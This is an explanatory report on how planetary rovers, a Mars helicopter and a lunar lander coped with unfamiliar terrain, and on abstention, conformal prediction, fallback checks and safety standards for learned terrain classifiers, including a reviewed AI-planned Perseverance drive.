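AutoNav, Perseverance's self-driving system, uses a program named ENav to plan a path over the stereo height map described earlier. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* describes how ENav ranks a list of candidate paths, then runs a slower calculation, Approximate Clearance Evaluation, on the top candidates to test whether they are safe. If they all fail, ENav continues down the list until a path passes. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) adds that ENav covers the ground up to 15 m ahead, checks each wheel separately against the height of the terrain, and accounts for "keep-in" and "keep-out" areas that human operators have marked.

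Software on the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity also detected hazards from the shape of the ground, using step height, tilt and roughness, according to *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (2025).

No learned terrain classifier appears to steer a rover on Mars. Maimone and colleagues describe none in their review of Perseverance's driving up to early 2026. In September 2026, Chiu and colleagues still presented learned traversability as a possible addition to the geometric system. They note that geometric methods are particularly well suited to places with little training data. The path-planning paper proposes a smaller role for learning, in which a model would help rank candidate paths but Approximate Clearance Evaluation would still determine which are safe. A bad ranking would then delay the rover without removing the safety check.

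Learned classifiers have run on Earth instead, where NASA used a version of SPOC in Curiosity's ground operations. SPOC-HiRISE assigns each 25 cm pixel in images from Mars orbit to one of 17 terrain classes. NASA JPL reports that it agrees with human labels more than 90% of the time, but an older SPOC version for rover images agreed with experts on only 40.85% of pixels.

SPOC-Lite can run on the class of processor that Perseverance carries, so limited computing power doesn't fully explain why classifiers have stayed off the rovers. Slow approval of flight software may be another reason. When Perseverance switched to new driving software in August 2025, engineers kept several new functions turned off. They had removed wheel motors from the test rover on Earth for another purpose, so they couldn't finish testing those functions in time.

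By October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.2 km, more than any other vehicle on another world. Geo.tv's *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026) reports that its project manager, Steven Lee, said 90% of its drives were autonomous. Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* gives the same share, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. It also explains that people choose the waypoints and AutoNav finds the way between them, so "autonomous" refers only to the driving between waypoints.

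Maimone and colleagues also put the autonomous share above 90%, but their breakdown of the distance driven up to 11 December 2025 gives a lower share for the mode in which the rover avoids hazards by itself.

| Driving mode | Response to a hazard | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Stops | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

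They don't explain the difference. The larger figure may include some of the unguarded driving, during which the rover can still use its cameras to measure its own motion. By the stricter measure, people set the exact path for almost a quarter of the distance.

### Soft ground that looked passable

Spirit became permanently stuck in sand in 2009, which ended its mission. No learned classifier was involved. If the surface looked like ground the rover had already crossed, the failure was a case of concept shift, and labelling the images would not have revealed it.

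Curiosity had a milder problem in 2014 in a sandy depression named Hidden Valley, where its wheels slipped more than its drivers expected and they turned back. The sand was in plain view, and a classifier that labelled it "sand" would have been right. More terrain labels would not have corrected the drivers' estimate of how much the wheels would slip on sand.

Perseverance met the same kind of shift in autumn 2024 on Summerland Trail, the slope mentioned earlier that was far less cohesive than the team expected. The climb began at 15 to 20 degrees, and planners expected it to be simple because the slope looked like loose ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had handled before. But many drives ended early with faults, even after the team raised the slip limit. The drivers then noticed rocks poking out of the surface on the northern side and reasoned that the ground there might be less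 slippery. They reached it by driving backwards across the slope, and the rover eventually got to the top.

Rocks were less helpful at Midtoya, another area near the crater rim. It had more rocks than Summerland Trail, but they were small and loose, and slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees. With that much slip, wheels that turn far enough to travel 10 m move the rover less than 60 cm. The science team gave up on studying the bedrock there. A model that had learned from Summerland Trail that exposed rocks mean better grip could have badly overestimated grip at Midtoya, even with the same rover and cameras.

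Summerland Trail is particularly good evidence of the limits of human checks, because experienced people had looked at the slope in advance and judged it easy. More people labelling the same images would probably have made the same judgement. Slip measurements from the first drives revealed the problem.

### Rules that did not fit the new ground

Early in Curiosity's mission, small, sharp rocks began to punch holes in its wheels. NASA reports that the rover's AutoNav did not avoid these rocks, and that the wear then prevented the team from using AutoNav. The software checked for geometric hazards, and the rocks were presumably too small to be classed as hazards.

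This was concept shift relative to what the designers expected, since ground that their rules treated as safe damaged the wheels. A learned classifier with the four AI4Mars labels would also have missed this hazard. The "big rock" label starts at a height of 30 cm, so specialists would have given a field of small sharp rocks some other label, and the classifier could have matched their labels perfectly. The sharp rocks were visible, but people could have labelled them as such only if someone had already known that sharpness mattered and added a category for it.

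NASA made Perseverance's wheels slightly larger in diameter and narrower than Curiosity's, with 48 gently curved treads instead of 24 chevron-shaped ones. Terrain labels based on damage to Curiosity's wheels may therefore be wrong for Perseverance, because ground that harmed Curiosity may be acceptable for it.

A rule can also be too strict in a new place. When Perseverance landed, ENav could not choose paths with a tilt above 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of Curiosity's test rover in pure sand dunes on Earth. For three years the limit allowed nearly all the driving the team wanted on the crater floor. Then, from March to May 2024, the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and the team could not use AutoNav for two months.

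Steep ground had become common, so a tilt rule that had rarely blocked the rover now blocked it all the time, even though the relation between tilt and safety had not necessarily changed. Elevation data from orbit can reveal this kind of shift without any terrain labels. The team later allowed steeper slopes after running many simulated drives under varied conditions. Summerland Trail shows the risk of allowing them, because a slope of 15 to 20 degrees can be easy or nearly impassable depending on what it is made of.

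### Scenery with too little texture

The Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, estimated its speed by tracking visual features on the ground with a downward-pointing camera. Engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain, and it suited the first five flights. By its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity had reached steep sand ripples with few features to track.

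The flight was a short vertical hop. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. In JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the most likely explanation is that errors in the speed estimate led to fast sideways motion at touchdown. In this account, the helicopter then hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, and the sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades, which snapped. The investigators consider other scenarios possible. According to SpaceNews, Ingenuity's first pilot, Håvard Grip, told reporters that steep local slopes may have contributed to the navigation errors.

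This was covariate shift, because the images had changed. The feature tracker was not a terrain classifier, and JPL's account does not describe a learned model. The team did not need labels to discover the problem, because a program can count the trackable features in an image without knowing whether the ground is sand or soil. There had been a warning four weeks earlier. JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) notes, in a caption to an image from Flight 70, that the smooth ripples had proved difficult to track.

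Perseverance's visual odometry, which computes the rover's motion from successive images, failed for a similar reason in late 2024, 34 times on a 75 m stretch of very plain ground. Those were 42% of all the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025, by which time the rover had driven more than 42 km. Failures were about 400 times as frequent per metre on that stretch as elsewhere, a concentration that the mission-wide success rate of 99.83% does not show.

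The rover stopped safely on its drives, which a helicopter in mid-air cannot do. On the third drive across the stretch, the drivers turned off the standard fault protection and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 m. They relied on a design specification that the rover can still free itself after 20 m of wheel motion without progress. Earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm, so the risk of sinking was low.

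### Craters in polar light

Athena, the lander on Intuitive Machines' IM-2 mission, reached the Moon's south polar region on 6 March 2025. NASA (2025) reports that it came to rest on its side in a crater, about 250 m from its intended site. In May, the company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, gave three causes after a review that included outside experts. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown during IM-2* (2025) lists them:

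- Noise and distortion prevented the laser altimeter from giving accurate readings.
- Low sunlight produced long shadows and dim conditions that reduced the precision of the landing systems.
- The optical navigation system relied on orbital images taken from an altitude of 100 km, which did not show how craters would look from lower down in polar light.

The changes in lighting and viewpoint were covariate shift, because a crater is still a crater when its appearance changes. Altemus did not estimate how much each cause contributed, and the altimeter fault alone could have been enough. *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) reports that the company's previous lander, IM-1, tipped over in 2024 after its laser altimeter failed to work properly.

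It is also unclear whether IM-2 used a trained model to recognise craters during its descent. Altemus said only that the company was feeding IM-2's images into its machine-learning algorithms to improve crater tracking.

People could not have checked the system on real images of this approach because no spacecraft had yet taken any from low altitude in the same light. They could instead have rendered artificial images from elevation data, with the Sun in the right position, and tested whether the software found craters at known locations. This test could have exposed the mismatch in appearance if the rendering had reproduced polar shadows accurately.

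Early impressions from the mission were unreliable. Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* (2025) reports that soon after the landing, the company's chief technology officer, Tim Crain, said he was proud of how well crater tracking had worked in the unusual light. Two months later, the review listed the tuning of crater recognition among the causes of the bad landing. The company's plans after IM-2 also meant a wait before it could confirm a fix. It intended to land its third mission near the equator and return to the south pole only on its fourth, so success on the third would be weak evidence that the fix worked in polar light.

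### Two drives planned from orbital images

In a demonstration led by JPL, Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December along waypoints planned by Claude, a vision-language model from Anthropic. Human planners normally choose the waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an AI model planned the route using high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models. The AI identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. The AI built the path from 10 m segments, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the programming language that rover drivers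 use.

Identifying sand ripples in an image is a form of terrain classification, even though the final output is a route. Neither account reports how many features the model identified correctly. Orbital images also lack detail that matters for a rover. At 25 cm per pixel, a rock 50 cm wide, the minimum width for "big rock" in AI4Mars, spans only two pixels.

The model's route had to pass three safeguards before the rover drove it. One was a review by JPL engineers, who made minor changes. In the example Anthropic gives, the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the rover's own cameras, which the model had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's announcement says the route was planned "without the input of human route planners". If Anthropic's account is correct, that is true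 of the first draft but not of the version sent to Mars.

The team also ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the review or the simulation came first.

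The last safeguard was AutoNav, the rover's own navigation system. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that AutoNav took over once the rover had its waypoints. It could therefore steer around a boulder that the model had missed in the orbital images.

### Checking commands and checking terrain

The figure of 500,000 variables measures how much of the rover's behaviour the simulation covered, not how many places on the ground anyone compared with the model's description of them. The terrain was simulated too, so the result depends on what the engineers assumed about it.

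Suppose the plan crosses a 20-degree slope that everyone believes is firm, and the simulation predicts 10% slip. The motors, temperatures and wheel positions might all stay within their limits. But if the real slope causes 94% slip, as Midtoya did, the rover will hardly move, even though the commands were valid and the software handled them correctly. Anthropic says the mission uses the simulation every day, so the plans for Summerland Trail probably passed through it too.

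AutoNav checks only the shape of the actual ground, so the rover detects soft sand mainly by slipping on it. Slip limits can then stop the drive before the slipping gets worse. This protects the rover but doesn't test whether the model had labelled the sand correctly.

Of the three safeguards, only the engineers' review compared the model's classification of the ground with a clearer view of the same ground. The engineers found at least one place where the orbital view was not good enough. But because they reviewed a route rather than a random sample of points, their changes can't be converted into an error rate. They would also have had little reason to examine places that the route avoided. If the model misclassified safe ground as a boulder field and the route went around it, the only effect would have been a slightly longer drive.

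Two successful drives provide very little statistical evidence. Even if they were independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 78% per drive. Counting the 456 m as about 46 segments of 10 m would give a limit of about 6% per segment, but neighbouring segments cross similar ground and are not independent. Both limits would apply to the whole system, including the engineers' changes and AutoNav, rather than to the model alone.

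Anthropic reports that engineers expect this approach to halve the time needed to plan routes. The effect on safety depends on which step is shortened. Engineers can stop drawing waypoints by hand and still keep the comparison with ground-level images, but shortening that comparison would weaken the only check of the model's terrain judgements.

### What the operating record leaves out

NASA has driven five rovers on Mars, too few for one trapped rover to give a useful estimate of how often soft ground ends a mission. The incidents described here also caused enough trouble for engineers to explain them. Rovers may have crossed many unfamiliar patches safely without anyone writing about it, so these cases do not show what share of new terrain is dangerous.

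Human drivers have also kept the rovers away from much of the worst ground by choosing waypoints, drawing keep-out zones and abandoning a destination when slip gets too high, as they did at Midtoya. A long safe record therefore reflects both the drivers' decisions and the software. Perseverance's 45.2 km of driving do not show that AutoNav would have been safe with randomly chosen waypoints, and they are even weaker evidence for the safety of a terrain classifier that was not steering the rover.

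No mission has published a comparison in which an unchecked classifier chose the route. Researchers can approximate one by running a classifier on stored images and comparing its output with the slip the rover later measured. The images from before the Summerland Trail drives would make a good test, because people misjudged that slope too. Chiu and colleagues tested methods on Perseverance data in a similar way. But replaying stored images can't show what would have happened on the slopes and sand patches the drivers avoided.

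## Deciding what to do when the classifier may be wrong

Many of Perseverance's drives on Summerland Trail ended early because the wheels slipped too much, and people then found another way up. A rover that steered by its own terrain classifier would need similar rules for when to act on a label. Engineers call it abstention when a classifier gives no label and leaves the decision to a fallback system or a person.

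### Weighing a delay against a trapped rover

The classical rule for abstention, which *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) traces to work by Chow in 1970, compares two costs. The classifier should abstain when

p × (cost of an error) > cost of waiting

where p is the probability that its label is wrong. Suppose a trapped rover costs as much as 1,000 lost days, waiting costs one day, and every wrong label leads to entrapment. The rover should then stop whenever p exceeds 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If only one wrong label in 50 would trap it, the limit on p rises to 5%.

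A rover that accepts a 0.1% risk of entrapment on each of 1,000 separate stretches of a mission has a 63% chance of getting trapped at least once. The average loss equals 1,000 days of waiting, so the trade is fair by this rule. A team with only one rover may still want a stricter limit on risk.

The rule needs accurate values of p, which are hardest to get after a distribution shift. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent checks without an error, all from the place where the rover will drive. Without these checks, the software has only the classifier's confidence to use. Suppose the classifier gives some ground an error probability of 0.05%, but is wrong about such ground 5% of the time in the new place. The software calculates an expected loss of half a day and lets the rover drive on, when the true expected loss is 50 days.

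The bright crust in the earlier example is an extreme case because the classifier's estimated error probability, 0.005%, was one-twentieth of the limit.

### How much abstention helps after a shift

Coverage is the share of images that a classifier labels when it can abstain, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. Lowering coverage usually lowers the risk, because the classifier drops the images it is least sure about. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to use labelled images to choose the confidence cut-off below which the classifier abstains. The team sets a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and a program looks for the cut-off that keeps the most images within those limits. The guarantee holds only for images from the same source as the labelled ones.

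Such a confidence cut-off can let through more errors than expected later in a mission. With a cut-off of 0.9, Wagstaff and colleagues' network for Curiosity images had an error rate of 16% in the test period. If its confidence had been accurate, the rate would have been at most about 10%.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares classifiers with an ideal one that always rejects its own mistakes first. An ideal classifier with 90% accuracy could reject 10% of cases and make no errors on the rest. The paper's tests used artificial data that the researchers sheared, rotated and moved, and cancer-detection images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The gap between the real and ideal classifiers grew as the shift became more severe, and the real classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

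Correcting the confidence values solves only part of this problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images. With only two labels, this does not change the ranking of pixels by confidence, so at a given coverage the classifier rejects the same pixels as before. The same paper found that, on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made confidence much more accurate but did not narrow the gap. Ensembles did narrow it, because they changed the ranking. In the crust example, any confidence limit strict enough to reject the crust would also reject average sand.

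Better rankings may be possible. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) proposes ranking images by likelihood ratios and tests this on altered images and images of unfamiliar categories. It reports that its methods had the best trade-off between risk and coverage in the tests it plots, and that they stayed stable at low coverage. This would matter to a cautious team, which accepts only the most confident labels and needs them to be right. But the tests used general image collections rather than terrain, so they provide little evidence about soil and sand.

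A sudden rise in abstentions can be a warning of distribution shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses source images to calculate a lower bound on coverage, the share of images the classifier accepts. The bound should hold with high probability, so the method treats coverage below it as a sign of shift. If the bound is 93% and the classifier accepts only 70 of the next 100 images, something has probably changed. The test needs no new labels, but it would miss the crust because the classifier would accept every crust pixel.

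### Giving a set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and a set with several labels works as a partial abstention. The split version uses a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Suppose the team has 19 calibration pixels, each from a different image, and accepts a miss rate α of 10%.

1. For each calibration pixel, subtract the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that pixel.
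2. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9, or position 18. Suppose the score there is 0.62.
3. For each new pixel, include every label with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.62, or 0.38.

A pixel with scores of 0.70 for soil and 0.22 for sand gets the set {soil}. A pixel with 0.52 for soil and 0.41 for sand gets {soil, sand}, and a cautious planner would then plan as if the pixel were sand.

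The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if nothing distinguishes the new pixel from the 19 calibration pixels. In that case, when all 20 scores are ranked together, the new pixel's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score lands in one of the top two positions, which happens at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the classifier's confidence values are inaccurate, although the sets are then larger.

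The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the 20 pixels is equally probable. A shift breaks this assumption. In world B of the earlier example, the dark patches that cover 30% of the image are all sand, but a confident classifier gives each of them the set {soil}. Even if the sets contain the correct label for 90% of the other pixels, they contain it for only 63% of all pixels.

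The guarantee has limits even without a shift. To reach a miss rate of 0.1%, the team needs at least 999 calibration pixels. With fewer, the position in step 2 is higher than n, so every set must include every label. The guarantee is also an average over all terrain. If big rock covers 3% of the ground, the sets could leave out the correct label for every big rock pixel and still be right for 97% of pixels. A team can prevent this by calibrating each terrain type separately, but it then needs enough labelled pixels of each type.

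Weighted conformal prediction handles covariate shift by weighting each calibration pixel in proportion to the density ratio p_target(x) / p_source(x), as importance weighting does. The guarantee requires the true ratio, but a rover team would have to estimate it. Ground that is rare in the calibration data also causes difficulty. In the earlier example of dusty bedrock, dusty pixels had a weight of 8 and the others about 0.63. If one of the 19 calibration pixels is dusty, a new dusty pixel accounts for 29% of the total weight. That exceeds the 10% miss rate, so the new pixel's prediction set has to include every label. This is safe, but it gives the planner no information about dusty bedrock, which is now common.

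Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs a steady supply of correct labels. After each new label, a program adjusts the working miss rate:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − m)

α is the target miss rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and m is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 if it didn't. With α at 10% and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. A set that contains the correct label raises the rate by 0.5 points.

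In the long run, the actual miss rate approaches 10% however the terrain changes. The guarantee is weaker early on. Once the working rate falls to zero or below, every set contains every possible label and can't miss. With a starting rate of 10%, this limits misses to 12 in the first 100 labels, but the first two or three sets could all miss. The method therefore offers the least protection just after a rover arrives somewhere new. Labels from the wheels could keep the method running between messages from Earth, but only for ground the rover has chosen to cross.

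### What the vehicle can fall back on

Once the classifier abstains, another part of the system has to decide what the vehicle does. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body through which European space agencies and industry write common space standards, describes a safety cage, a set of rules that block or override a model's output before it can lead to a catastrophe. In one example, a learned model estimates the distance between two spacecraft from images, and a Kalman filter, a conventional method for tracking motion, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the model's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can rely on other sensors or move away.

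The handbook's advice is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second learned model can introduce new failures. This advice is hard to follow for terrain because, although the laws of motion limit how far a spacecraft can travel in a second, no similar law determines whether the next patch of ground is sand. A rover therefore needs several partial checks.

The earliest available check is the shape of the ground. Chiuchiarelli and colleagues assign each slope a cost between 0 and 1. The cost rises slowly up to 30 degrees, then faster, and reaches 1 at 70 degrees. Their formula gives a 20-degree slope a cost of only 0.22. Perseverance's slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about that angle at Midtoya, so a geometric check with these values would have provided little protection there.

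Their weighted sum of appearance and geometry costs can also hide a warning from one of the two layers. With equal weights, an impassable slope with a geometry cost of 1 and an appearance cost of 0.2 gets 0.6, while ground with a cost of 0.7 on both measures gets 0.7, so the planner would prefer the impassable slope. Rejecting any ground that fails the geometric check would prevent this, and engineers have proposed keeping that kind of final check for Perseverance. Chiuchiarelli and colleagues add a second network that estimates roughness, but it has the same design as the terrain classifier and was trained on the same 670 synthetic images, so unfamiliar light could cause errors in both at once.

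Slip monitoring can detect soft ground that looks and measures the same as safe ground. But if the software checks after every 50 cm of wheel motion and slip is 94%, the rover has advanced 3 cm by the first check. By then the wheels are on the soft ground and may have started to dig in. Measuring slip also depends on visual odometry, which often failed when Perseverance crossed nearly featureless ground. Smooth sand could therefore cause both the classifier and the slip monitor to fail.

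Slowing down helps fast vehicles more than it helps rovers. An off-road vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 6.7 m to stop from 5 m/s, but about 2.3 m from half that speed. A Mars rover travels at a few centimetres per second and stops almost at once, so shortening the distance between slip checks matters more than lowering its speed.

A rover can test doubtful ground by driving only its front wheels a short way onto it, measuring the slip, and backing out if the slip is high. This puts only part of the vehicle at risk and, unlike a photograph, gives direct evidence about the ground under the wheels. The test can still miss a soft pocket a metre further on, and on a steep slope the rover may not be able to reverse.

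Stopping isn't always safe either. ECSS warns that the move from an unsafe state to a safe one can pass through other unsafe states. A rover halfway up a loose slope may slide if it stops there, so engineers also have to plan how it will retreat to safe ground.

Tests of complete systems are less common than tests of classifiers. Jia and colleagues' field trials support combining learned estimates of bumpiness with the shape of the ground, but they don't test what happens when a classifier abstains. Perseverance's two drives in December 2025 don't show how much each layer of checks contributed, because no comparison drive left out a layer.

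### When the answer comes a day later

A person can judge an image that the classifier can't, but asking takes longer when the robot is farther away. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, and the reply takes just as long. Rover teams usually send new instructions about once per Martian day, so a question that comes up during a drive may delay the rover for the rest of that day.

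Suppose a rover makes 100 terrain decisions in a day's drive, one every 2 m, and stops for help whenever its classifier abstains. If the classifier abstains on 1% of decisions, independently, the rover has a 37% chance of finishing the drive without stopping. If a shift raises the rate to 5%, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the rover drives about 40 m on average before its first stop. Jia and colleagues' robot needed help eight times on its longer route of 370 m. If each answer had taken a day, that route would have taken more than a week.

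A signal to the Moon and its reply take less than three seconds. If a person can answer within about 15 minutes, the rover loses only a hundredth of a day by waiting, and the cost rule lowers the stopping limit from 0.1% to 0.001%. A lunar rover should therefore ask far more often than a Mars rover with the same classifier. A Mars team can lose less time to waiting if the rover sends images of the next stretch before it needs to cross it, or does scientific work in the meantime.

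The simple rule also assumes that waiting for a person to check the ground removes the danger, but that person may not recognise a trap in a photograph. The table compares several choices for ground with a 1% chance of trapping the rover. All the figures are invented, and entrapment again counts as a loss of 1,000 days.

| Choice | Delay | Remaining chance of entrapment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
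| Drive on | None | 1% | 10 days |
| Ask a person who recognises half of such traps | 1 day | 0.5% | 6 days |
| Ask a person who recognises none of them | 1 day | 1% | 11 days |
| Probe first, finding 90% of traps | 0.1 days | 0.11% | 1.2 days |
| Take a detour over known firm ground | 2 days | Almost none | 2 days |

The 0.11% for probing includes a 0.01% chance that the probe itself traps the rover. If people could recognise 95% of the traps, the rover would lose 1.5 days by asking them, only slightly more than by probing. If the hazard is invisible, asking is worse than driving on, because the rover loses a day and then takes the same risk.

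### What safety guidance requires in a new environment

Space, automotive and aviation bodies have published guidance on learned systems, but none of it specifies how many images specialists must label in a new environment.

| Guidance | Data from the new environment | Human review | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS handbook | Recommends data that match the expected conditions | Recommends experts for labelling, and lists a human veto as one possible safeguard | Open, with many suggestions |
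| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Requires evidence from relevant driving scenarios | Sets no labelling check for each new place | Manufacturer chooses and justifies it |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Requires suitable data sets for the intended use | Sets no labelling check for each new place | Manufacturer chooses and justifies it |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Expects representative data for the declared conditions | Expects human oversight, but not labels from each new place | Sets objectives and suggests ways to meet them |

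ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. Under the definition that ECSS reproduces, this concerns hazards from a function that isn't good enough for its task, or from foreseeable misuse. An example would be a classifier that runs exactly as designed but labels soft sand as soil. The standard separates known hazardous situations from unknown ones, and its goal is to make both acceptably rare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI specifically, including its data sets and its monitoring after release. Both apply to road vehicles, so a rover team could use their methods but isn't required to.

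The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most formal treatment of operating conditions. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed operational design domain of the learned part. The design domain lists the conditions under which the learned part should work, and guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in use. For a rover, it might cover the height of the Sun, the slope of the ground and the amount of dust. The ranges can depend on each other. For example, steep slopes might be allowed only in good light. Issue 02 covers only models that stay fixed after approval, so it does not apply to a classifier that retrains itself during a drive.

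It is difficult to show that the evidence covers the whole domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), say that EASA's guidance requires proof of complete coverage, but that existing methods work poorly when there are many conditions. Ten conditions with five ranges each give almost 10 million combinations.

Torens and Gupta (2025), also at DLR, list two duties from certification guidance: monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking whether they match the training distribution. A vehicle can check some conditions easily, such as whether the time is between 10 am and 2 pm. But a rover cannot determine the strength of the soil ahead from its clock, tilt sensor or novelty score. Every measured condition on Summerland Trail could have been within its permitted range while the ground was too loose.

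EASA's guidance is also written for systems under more human control than a Mars rover can be. In Issue 02, Level 2 systems may act automatically, but a person must be able to override them at any time. Nobody on Earth can do that during a drive, because signals take several minutes to reach Mars. A rover that steers by its own labels would be closer to Level 3, which Issue 02 doesn't cover. EASA published a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance towards Level 3, on 3 June 2026 and opened it to comments for 10 weeks (EASA, 2026). That paper, written for a September conference, still describes Issue 03 as proposed.

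The conference paper also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A driver who has minutes to approve hundreds of terrain labels may have the authority to reject them but not enough time to check them. The paper adds that some software tools may not need formal approval if people or other systems fully and independently verify their output. By that reasoning, a terrain map that experts check completely on Earth would need less evidence than the same map used on board a rover.

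The November 2024 edition of the ECSS handbook, still listed in ECSS's *Active Handbooks* in August 2026, contains advice rather than requirements and excludes software on which lives depend. It recommends comparing the data with the operational design domain, including the worst cases, but notes that real data are rarely available before a space mission. Laboratory images come from the real equipment, but the light and temperature may differ from those on the mission. Simulated images are plentiful, but someone has to establish that they resemble real ones. A team that follows this advice before launch will therefore still need to compare its data with real conditions after landing.

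ECSS recommends continued monitoring and notes that performance can fall even when every input stays within the tested range, because the model may meet difficult inputs more often. It also suggests logging the inputs and outputs whenever the safety cage rejects a model's answer. Those images would be useful for specialists to label, but they exclude cases where the cage accepted a wrong answer.

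The handbook describes shadow deployment, in which an updated model runs alongside the old one without controlling anything. A rover team could do the same with a classifier in a new place. People would plan the first drives while the classifier labelled the same ground, and the team would compare its labels with the experts' labels and the measured slip. Each drive would provide evidence about the ground it crossed before the classifier influenced the route.
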